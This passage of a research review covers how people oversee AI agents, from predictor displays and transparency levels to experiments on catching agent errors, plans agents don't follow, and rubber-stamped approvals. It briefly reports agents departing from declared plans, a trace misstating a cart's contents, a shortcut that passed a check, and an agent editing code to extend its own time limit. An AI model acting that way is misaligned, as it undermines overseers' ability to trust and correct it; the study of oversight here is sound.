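Practice and planted errors help overseers stay good at predicting what a system will do. Designers have also tried to do part of the forecasting for overseers by displaying the agent's plans and predictions. Experiments suggest that these displays help people accept good advice, but the evidence that they help people catch bad advice is much weaker.

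### Paths and boundaries

An early version of the idea is the predictor display, which shows where a vehicle or process is heading. It is most useful for things that respond slowly, such as large ships. A helmsman who turns the rudder sees little change at first, and by the time the ship is visibly swinging, it may be too late to stop the swing.

A simple predictor extends the ship's present motion forward by a time *τ*:

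$$\hat{x}(t+\tau) = x(t) + v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2$$

Here *x* is how far the ship is to one side of its course, *v* is its sideways speed and *a* its sideways acceleration. Suppose the ship is on course but drifting at 0.2 meters per second, which is hard to notice, and accelerating at 0.005 meters per second squared. It will be 21 meters off course in one minute and 117 meters off in three. The predictor draws this as a curve on the chart, so the navigator doesn't have to work it out.

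Errors grow in the same way. If the true acceleration is 0.004, the one-minute forecast is wrong by about 2 meters and the three-minute forecast by 16. Linköping University's *Explain yourself* describes a project that built a ship predictor that shows how different GPS filter settings change the predicted movement. A crew using it can see that the curve depends partly on which settings someone chose.

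The formula also assumes that the forces on the ship stay the same, which is reasonable for a few minutes if nobody touches the controls. A coding agent has no equivalent of momentum. Its next command depends on what it finds in the next file, so a display can't predict its behavior just from what it is doing now. The display has to rely on the agent's own plan, or on a trial run on a copy of the server.

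Ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed in the late 1980s, shows operators the limits a system must stay within. For example, a boiler display might draw the safe combinations of temperature and pressure as a region, with a dot for the boiler's current state. The operator can see how close the dot is to the edge without calculating. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes such an interface for the petrochemical industry. Operators who used it performed better and diagnosed faults better than those who used the existing display.

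An ecological display for the company server in the earlier example would mark every folder that a program still reads. The developer could watch whether the agent was getting close to a marked folder, without needing to predict the order in which it deletes things. But somebody has to discover that the billing program reads the folder before the display can mark it, whereas engineers can work out a boiler's limits from physics.

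### The three levels of agent transparency

Transparency means showing the overseer an agent's goals and plans, its reasoning and its predicted outcomes. The best-known model of transparency is the SAT model, from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) introduced the model, which describes what an interface should show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

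| SAT level | What the interface shows | Example for the cleaning agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | The agent is freeing up disk space and will delete this folder next |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account | Nobody has modified the folder in fourteen months |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty | The deletion will free 40 gigabytes, with a 2% chance that a program still needs the folder |

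SAT's third level shows the overseer a prediction, but this doesn't guarantee that the overseer can predict what will happen, which is Endsley's third level. The overseer may not read the prediction, or may believe it when it is wrong. An agent with no information about the billing program could put the risk of failure at 2% when failure is certain. A developer who trusted that number would foresee less than one who ignored the screen and thought about what the folder was for.

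Chen and colleagues expected that seeing how an unreliable agent reasons would make people trust it less, so they did not expect transparency to increase trust in general. They also suggested that when time is short, overseers might need only two of the three levels, the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning. In a 2017 review for Australia's defense department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested this.

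### Choosing between two plans

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people manage uncrewed vehicles with an agent's help. In the US military's IMPACT project, the agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as a backup, and participants chose one. The researchers knew which plan was better, so they could measure how often participants accepted the agent's advice when it was right (the hit rate) and how often they refused it when it was wrong (the correct rejection rate, which is the overseer's catch rate).

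*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), an early IMPACT experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, compared three displays. The first showed only the agent's plans, the second added its reasoning, and the third added what it was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara reports that hits rose from about 76% to 87% and then 89%, while correct rejections rose from about 55% to 67% and then 81%. Neither response time nor workload differed significantly between the displays.

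This is one of the most encouraging results for transparency, because people caught many more of the agent's mistakes. But the supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so participants could use it to detect the error. If a real agent has misunderstood something, its explanation will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

The researchers later tested predicted outcomes more directly. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) had 53 students choose between plans from an agent that was right in five of every eight missions. Every display showed the agent's reasoning, and some also showed projections or uncertainty. Students made more correct choices when the display included projections, with no measured increase in workload, though they took a few seconds longer to respond. A second, smaller IMPACT study found no difference in performance.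 That is weak evidence against projections, since a small study can easily miss a modest benefit.

*Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two studies, concludes that transparency improved decisions but that showing uncertainty may make an agent seem less usable and less trustworthy. Lower trust is appropriate when an agent is uncertain, but it still gives companies a commercial reason to leave the uncertainty out.

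Participants soon learn to check an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight, whereas the overseer of a good coding agent may see hundreds of correct actions in a row. The IMPACT results may therefore overstate how carefully overseers would read the same information at work.

### Do people foresee more?

Choosing the right plan doesn't require much projection, because a participant can pick the faster vehicle without picturing what will happen on the mission. Only a few studies have tested whether transparency improves people's awareness, and their results conflict.

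In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated robotic vehicle that traveled with a squad of soldiers. One group saw the vehicle's current status. A second group also saw the conditions that affected its reasoning, and a third saw all of this plus its projected status and uncertainty. The researchers expected each addition to increase the students' awareness of the situation, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered questions about it.

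Selkowitz and colleagues later ran an experiment with the same kind of vehicle and got a better result for projection. They paused the simulation when the vehicle met an obstacle and asked SAGAT-style questions at all three levels. The level 3 scores, which Bhaskara reports separately, were highest when the display included predicted outcomes. They were significantly higher than when it showed only basic information, or basic information and reasoning. When the display also showed uncertainty, the scores no longer differed significantly from those for any other display.

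The level 3 questions were about the projected outcomes of the vehicle's actions, which the better display had just shown. People who answered correctly may have remembered the agent's forecast rather than made their own. Remembering it is still useful if the forecast is right. To find out whether people would notice a wrong forecast, researchers would have to show them some and score their answers against what happened afterward.

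Some of this research has involved professionals. Koen van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, combines a review of 17 studies with an experiment on ships that avoid collisions autonomously. The review found an overall trend in favor of transparency, with promising results for awareness and performance when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the kind of agent, and how well designers integrated the extra information into the main display.

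For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. The thesis concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for supervising autonomous ships safely. Because the navigators knew the job well, the result is more relevant to expert overseers than another experiment with students would be. But an effect on situation awareness as a whole doesn't establish that transparency helps people project what a system will do.

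More information can also make people perform worse. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. Participants used more fuel when they saw the agent's reasoning and a forecast of each route's effect on total resource use than when they saw the reasoning alone. In another experiment by the same group, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when an agent explained why it wanted to reroute a convoy. This benefit disappeared when participants also saw the time at which the agent had received its information, perhaps because they weren't sure how to interpret an old report.

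### Accepting more without catching more

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger experiment at the University of Western Australia, in which 131 students each worked through 200 missions. For every mission, a program called the Recommender compared two uncrewed vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, adjusted the scores for conditions such as rain, and recommended one. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The Recommender was right 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants that it was only reasonably reliable.

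In half the missions, participants saw only how much weight the Recommender gave to each quality. In the other half, they also saw bar graphs of the scores it had calculated, including the predicted effect of the conditions. If the Recommender overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and if it miscalculated the effect, the graph showed the wrong number. Participants could catch either mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

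On average, participants accepted 86% of correct recommendations with the simpler display and 91% with the fuller one. But they rejected 72% of wrong recommendations with the simpler display and 73% with the fuller one, not a significant difference. Over 400 recommendations, these rates give the following results.

| Recommendation and response | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted (hit) | 258 | 273 |
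| Right, refused | 42 | 27 |
| Wrong, refused (correct rejection) | 72 | 73 |
| Wrong, accepted | 28 | 27 |
| Total correct choices | 330 (82.5%) | 346 (86.5%) |

Fifteen of the 16 extra correct choices came from accepting good advice. The fuller display therefore helps an overseer who wants to get the most out of a fallible assistant, but it gives almost no help to one who needs to stop an agent from making a mistake such as deleting the wrong folder.

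In the practice session, which was their first 20 missions, participants had no recommendations and chose correctly about 83% of the time. With the Recommender and the simpler display, they were about as accurate and decided roughly two seconds faster. So the aid alone mainly saved them time, and they needed to see how it worked to become more accurate. This comparison may overstate the aid's benefit, because participants would probably have improved with practice anyway.

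### Why the catch rate didn't move

Signal detection theory explains how people can get better at telling right advice from wrong without rejecting more of the wrong advice. It separates sensitivity (*d′*), which is how well people distinguish the two, from bias (*c*), which is how readily they agree:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

*H* is the share of right advice that a person accepts, *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on a normal distribution. A negative *c* means the person leans toward agreeing. Better sensitivity leads a person to accept more right advice (hits) and reject more wrong advice (correct rejections), while a stronger lean toward agreeing leads them to accept more of both kinds of advice, which raises hits but lowers correct rejections.

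In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment, the fuller display raised people's average sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15, but also made them readier to agree, with bias going from −0.25 to −0.39. These changes roughly canceled out when the advice was wrong. If only sensitivity had changed, the average rates imply that people would have rejected about 77% of the wrong recommendations instead of 73%.

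Other studies have found the same pattern. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that more transparency raised hits from 88% to 94% but did not significantly change correct rejections. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined six experiments that used the same or a very similar vehicle task. On average, transparency made people more accurate and faster, reduced their perceived workload and raised their trust. It also made them more inclined to agree with the advice, and the gain in accuracy came from hits rather than correct rejections.

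All six experiments come from one research group, so they may share features that produce this result. Neither of the two newest experiments alone showed a significant overall gain in sensitivity. In the second, a gain appeared only when comparing people who saw the two displays in the last third of the session, which suggests that people need practice to use the extra information. The early IMPACT experiment is an exception, since correct rejections rose a great deal. Transparency can therefore raise the catch rate, but designers shouldn't assume that it will.

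One possible reason for the bias is that people may treat seeing the reasoning behind advice as a substitute for testing it. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues let participants verify the advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. With more transparency, participants verified the advice less often and their decisions were no more accurate.

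Leaning toward agreement can be sensible, though. Suppose an overseer can't tell whether a particular recommendation is right and knows only that the agent is right with probability *r*. Accepting it is the better bet if

$$\frac{\text{cost of accepting wrong advice}}{\text{cost of refusing right advice}} < \frac{r}{1-r}$$

An aid that is right 75% of the time is right three times for every time it is wrong. If wrongly agreeing and wrongly refusing are equally bad, as they roughly were for a student choosing vehicles, an unsure participant should agree. But suppose someone is overseeing deletions, where repairing a bad one takes five hours and refusing a harmless one wastes ten seconds. A wrong approval then wastes 1,800 times as much time as a wrong refusal. The overseer should refuse when unsure even if the agent is right 99.9% of the time, since it is then right only 999 times for every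 time it is wrong. Displays that make people more willing to agree are therefore most dangerous where mistakes do the most harm, which is where companies most want human oversight.

### Confidence ratings and optional explanations

An agent could counteract this bias by telling people when its advice is uncertain. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this by showing about half their participants whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They told participants that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which was accurate. Overall, participants who saw the labels did no better than those who didn't.

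They did pay attention to the labels. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also rejected more of its correct recommendations when it was less confident, and these effects balanced out. The fuller display didn't change this pattern.

A confidence rating thus makes people more suspicious of some errors and less suspicious of others. This helps if the agent is unsure about its serious mistakes. But the agent would probably label the deletion of the billing folder "highly confident", because the folder's modification date is clear and it has no information about the billing program. The developer would then be less likely to question the deletion.

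Another idea is to show the explanation only when people ask for it, because they might then read it more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tried this in both of their experiments. Participants chose the fuller display in only 41% of missions on average, although it appeared at once and didn't clutter the screen. 12 of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never opened it. People were no more accurate when they had the choice than when the fuller display was always shown.

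People opened the explanation more often for missions they thought were difficult. But they opened it about as often for low-risk missions (37%) as for high-risk ones (40%), where a mistake cost them more of their bonus. An overseer with the same habit will check confusing commands and skip simple ones, including those that could do harm, such as a command to delete an old folder.

In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. Transparency helped these participants, but the messages did not improve their accuracy.

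### When there is little time to read

In nearly all these experiments, the system waits for the participant. The Recommender made one proposal and did nothing until the person answered or the 25 seconds ran out. This is much more like an agent that pauses for approval than one that keeps working while somebody watches.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared time limits of 25 and 12 seconds. With less time, people used the aid's advice less accurately, detected fewer of its errors, and reported more workload. Detecting errors is the part of the job that matters most to an overseer. Transparency improved people's accuracy, but it didn't protect them from the effect of time pressure.

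Even 12 seconds is a long time when overseeing a fast agent. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's participants took an average of 10.7 seconds to reach a correct decision with the fuller display, down from 11.7 with the simpler one. An agent that takes a step every five seconds would have taken two more steps by then. Saving one second also does little for the developer in the earlier example, who needs 35 seconds to respond to a deletion that becomes permanent after two seconds. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can use a transparency display with only a second or two to act. A good first experiment would test Chen and colleagues' suggestion that showing actions and outcomes might be enough when time is short.

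People may also respond to time pressure by relying more on the machine. In two visual search experiments, time pressure made people less accurate when they worked without an aid, but not when they had a highly reliable one. But people with the aid searched less and followed its recommendations without checking them thoroughly, and their accuracy with the aid was lower than the aid's accuracy alone. People using such an aid are unlikely to be looking for its rare mistakes.

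Supervising an agent that keeps acting may also be harder than judging its proposals. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control room simulator. Transparency helped when automation controlled individual components, such as a pump or valve, but not when it carried out whole procedures by itself, which is closer to what an AI agent does. One experiment with a few procedures isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that the results from Plan A and Plan B apply to agents that keep acting.

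Transparency could still help with fast systems if the agent shows its plan early enough to give the overseer time to act. Suppose the agent displays a ten-step plan as it begins the first step, then takes a step every five seconds. If deleting the billing folder is step 10, the command appears 45 seconds later and becomes permanent two seconds after that. The developer needs 35 seconds to stop it and has 47. If the deletion is step 3, the developer has only 12 seconds, which is too few. With these numbers, the plan gives enough warning only if the deletion is step 8 or later.

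This works only if the plan names the folder and the agent follows the plan. The developer must also spot the dangerous step among nine harmless ones, and the experiments on agreement give little reason to expect a clear, well-reasoned plan to make the developer suspicious. It is a separate question whether current coding agents' plans and traces are good enough for this.

Explanations can also come before the work begins, when nobody is in a hurry. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified ship collision task in which an imperfect aid gave advice. Participants followed the aid more and performed better when the instructions explained which features of the situation it used. Following an aid more isn't always good, as the vehicle experiments show. But a developer who learns beforehand that the cleaning agent judges folders only by modification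 date has time to think of folders that programs read but never change.

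## Do today's agent interfaces let people see trouble coming?

Current agents show their users a lot of information, but very little of it is about the future. Researchers have mostly tested whether people can use this information to find errors in finished work, and people miss many of those errors. Developers and scientists who use agents seem to do much of their useful forecasting before the agent starts.

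### What the user sees

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for agents that use a web browser, has most of the features that current interfaces share. It begins with a plan that the user can edit. As the agent works, a written trace describes each action, and the user can watch the browser live. The system also saves screenshots, groups actions under short summaries, and gives an answer at the end. A similar interface for the cleaning agent in the earlier example might look like this.

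| Element | What the developer would see | Awareness it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "List the folders, then delete those unchanged for a year" | Projection of the agent's actions (level 3) |
| Live trace | Each command, with a reason for it | Perception and some comprehension (levels 1 and 2) |
| Screenshots | The list of folders and dates | Perception (level 1) |
| Final summary | "Deleted 12 folders and freed 40 gigabytes" | Comprehension of what has happened (level 2) |

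Only the plan is about the future, and it lists steps without the predicted outcomes that the SAT model calls for.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes other interfaces, including checklists that show an agent's plan and dashboards that alert the user when the agent keeps retrying something or its costs jump. These alerts could help users predict what an agent will do, because an agent that keeps hitting a restriction may soon try to work around it. In *AgentGUI*'s small experiment, people found key information about an agent's past actions 38% faster with a redesigned display.

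*From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, an interface that draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and marks the agent's errors. The user can return to an earlier point and start a new branch with a correction, such as a reminder to settle a web page's design before building it. The correction changes what the agent does next, but it would not bring back a folder the agent deleted in the first branch unless the software also restored the disk.

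### Plans that agents don't follow

Developers often rely too heavily on an agent's plan. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Several reviewed an agent's work largely by reading its plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with three fairly small open-weight models. Each model wrote a plan and then worked through the task. Software checked whether it completed every step in the planned order, allowing extra actions between steps. The models kept to their plans in 12% to 25% of runs on a set of real coding problems, and in 42% to 68% on one set of website tasks. They followed at most 4% of coding plans with more than ten steps, although there were few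 such plans.

This is a strict standard, since an agent that deletes the right folders in the wrong order would fail it. Larger models may also do better. But an overseer who reads a ten-step plan and expects a deletion at step 10 needs the order to be right, because it determines how much time they have to stop the deletion.

Designers can make plans more reliable without changing what the overseer sees. When Oota and colleagues used software that forced the models to work the way they had said they would, success on the coding problems rose from 36% to 44%. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analyzed 21,120 runs by coding agents and found that periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations. They also found that agents with a poor plan performed worse than agents with no plan, so an agent that follows its plan is easier to predict but not necessarily safer.

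Users do notice when an agent departs from what they agreed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users reported. In 11.5% of the reports, an agent left the expected course, such as a plan it had shared with the user. In another 13.0%, an agent broke explicit instructions. These percentages are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often agents go off course.

### Errors that people miss in a trace

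*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reports three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 participants each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the system three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

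The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The trace itself could be wrong. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, and the trace listed three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Even an overseer who reads such a trace carefully will be wrong about the current state, and any forecast based on it will probably be wrong too.

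For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in prose and linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citation summary, and 65% with the specification.

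Each design came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this gap. But participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart's focus on process was also a problem. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." A plan shown in advance gives the same impression with even less detail, so it may reassure an overseer just as easily.

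The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the standard trace for four and the new interface for the other four. The paper reports averages, and the counts can be calculated from them.

| Result | Standard trace | New interface |
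|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The effect on accuracy was small, with the two averages differing by 0.18 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = 0.18). The counts show that all of it came from accepting right answers, while the catch rate didn't change. The experiments where students chose between uncrewed vehicles showed the same pattern.

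People recognized errors faster with the new interface (*g* = −0.65), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. They were also more confident when they missed an error (*g* = 0.85, 95% CI 0.01 to 1.88). One possible reason is that the interface put a green check mark next to each requirement the trace reported as met. The researchers added these marks by hand and deliberately followed the trace, even where it was wrong.

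Even with the new interface, people took nearly four minutes to recognize an error. An agent that takes a step every five seconds would take 46 more steps in that time.

### Code that looks fine

Programmers also miss many errors in an agent's work, even though they can run the code to test it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, its code had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

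Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the automatic checks, but much of it couldn't have revealed the defect. For example, one program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

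In 40 cases, participants tested something that could plausibly go wrong given the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other routes. In five cases, participants had the evidence in front of them but didn't understand what it meant, so they reached level 1 of situation awareness but not level 2.

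Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that overseers need to know the work itself, and that experience with agents doesn't teach them to check it. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

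A visible failure may make people more careful, but a single task with correct code may undo much of that benefit. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Some defects were much harder to find than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each task. Still, the 11 cases came from only six people, and a larger study could easily find a weaker effect.

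### From finding errors to foreseeing them

These studies measure how well people recognize errors that already exist. In the last two Magentic-UI studies and in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants judged finished work. The first Magentic-UI study involved running agents, but the researchers scored only the results. Nobody asked participants what the agent would do next, so there are no level 3 answers to score.

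The results still bear indirectly on projection. Someone who doesn't notice that a program ignores refunds won't foresee that it will overcharge customers once it is in use. Choosing a good test also takes some foresight, because the programmer has to guess where the agent probably went wrong. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capitalization, ran a test for it, and found that the program failed.

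But the catch rates don't measure foresight. Finished work contains evidence that doesn't exist earlier, which makes errors easier to recognize than to predict. An overseer may also foresee trouble without being able to find a particular error. A developer who knows that an agent is bad at accounting rules can keep it away from the billing code without having to review its work there.

Researchers could fairly easily turn the aquarium task into a test of projection by pausing the agent when it fails to find the youth price and asking participants whether it will search elsewhere, ask the user or make an estimate. They could then check the predictions against what the agent did in the rest of the run.

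Reviewing finished work can also improve later forecasts if people look at how the agent did it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass.

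The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Knowing about it made it possible to predict that the agent would fail whenever the chosen fly was unusual. Someone who had checked only the answer would have expected the agent to succeed on the next group of flies.

### Watching an agent at work

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to live oversight, though it used recordings. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a preselected checkbox for sharing the user's data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI web-browsing agent, doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, or skip the rest if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

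On ten of the sites, people avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often on four sites and less often on two. For example, 80% avoided the preselected box when overseeing the agent, compared with 33% when working alone.

Much of this improvement may be due to the agent. When the researchers tested Operator alone, it avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. At least 91% of overseers avoided the manipulation on each of those 11 sites, compared with between 25% and 82% on the five where it asked. On four of these five, overseers still did better than people working alone, so stopping to ask may well have helped. But it left the decision to the overseers, and many made the wrong one. Only about 11 people saw each site in each condition, so the percentages for individual sites are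 rough.

Participants typically intervened when the agent first did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This is a simple and useful form of projection, since it requires only an expectation of how a careful person would do the task. It doesn't help when the harmful step looks normal, such as deleting an old folder during a cleanup, which a developer would expect the agent to do.

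Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent did things. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the professional developers they interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time, probably because they gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. When the developers did look for trouble, they relied on rough signs such as an unusually long run. One said that an agent starts doing "random things" after 30 minutes to an hour, a pattern that lets the developer predict when the agent will fail without reading the trace.

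Agents have taken on longer tasks since the interviews, which took place in July and August 2025. Longer tasks make the trace longer and skipping it riskier. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of surveyed software practitioners said they sometimes read less of an agent's reasoning or skipped it because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading the messages at 240 words per minute would take about half an hour.

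Software could help people read an agent's record. Sun and colleagues found that grouping the evidence in the record by behavior usually helped language models pick out the decisions a user should check.

A good display might instead show one sign that predicts later trouble. At the biology lab, another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines rise and fall together, something is wrong with the data, and the labels will be wrong too. The researcher can see this in seconds, before the agent produces any labels.

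The plot can't reveal every error. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes up the two conventions will attach every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks fine. The lab also doesn't watch its agents continuously, so the example illustrates how monitoring could work but doesn't test it. The plot is useful only if the researcher knows how flies walk. A developer would need similar knowledge to choose a warning sign for the company server, such as whether any program has read a folder since last night.

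### Acting before the agent starts

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did much of their oversight in advance. Some limited what the agent could do. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, and others wrote standing instructions or tried agents out in a sandbox. But some accepted the default settings.

Developers also planned with the agent. They revised its plan, told it which approach to use, and sometimes wrote the most important code themselves. This gives the overseer a clearer expectation of what the agent should do, although the agent may still depart from the plan. Many divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. That shortens the projection horizon, because the developer only has to foresee what the agent will do with one function before checking the result.

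Participants in Tang and colleagues' study were happy to let an agent fill in forms or search through settings, but wanted to make financial and other consequential decisions themselves. One suggested that the agent offer its top three choices and let the user decide. An overseer who keeps a decision this way doesn't have to predict how the agent would make it.

Joint planning takes effort, and it's hard to know how much to specify. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents misread vague plans, but writing detailed ones could take so much work that using an agent was no longer worthwhile. In one small test at the biology lab, an agent did slightly worse with a minimal prompt than with a detailed one, but the detailed prompt made the run more expensive. The lab's researchers also worried that a very detailed prompt might give away the solution, so a success would reveal little about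 how the agent would perform for other scientists.

The evidence for acting in advance comes mostly from interviews and fieldwork, which show what people do but not how much harm it prevents. The two main sources aren't fully independent, because Samir Passi co-wrote both. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

How a developer limits an agent affects how much of its behavior they have to predict. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) measured whether coding agents followed written instructions in project files. They did so more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. A developer who writes "never delete anything on the shared drive" therefore still has to predict whether the agent will obey. Removing the agent's permission to delete files there makes that prediction unnecessary, as long as the agent can't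 restore the permission itself.

Agents sometimes try to change their own limits. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Even a limit that the agent can't change protects only against dangers somebody thought of. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers based their limits on failures they had imagined or already experienced.

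## When does approval become rubber-stamping?

Approval prompts can help developers catch dangers that their limits miss, but only if they consider each action before approving it, and many don't. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. These accounts don't show how many dangerous actions get through, or whether the same people would stop at a prompt that looked wrong.

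### Telling rubber-stamping from agreement

An overseer rubber-stamps a prompt if they would have made the same decision whatever the action was. Nobody can observe this for a single prompt. Over many prompts, though, researchers can mix in harmful actions and compare how often people approve them with how often they approve harmless ones:

$$D = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{harmless}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{harmful})$$

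An overseer who approves everything scores 0, and so does one who tosses a coin. A perfect overseer scores 1.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke an instruction from the user. The volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 92% of the harmless actions and 55% of the harmful ones, so *D* was 0.37. They approved far too many harmful actions, but they weren't simply rubber-stamping, because they were less likely to approve an action if it was harmful.

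A score near 0 shows that the review isn't protecting anyone, but the overseer may still have read the prompt carefully and not understood it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A good test for rubber-stamping therefore uses actions that people would easily recognize as dangerous if they looked.

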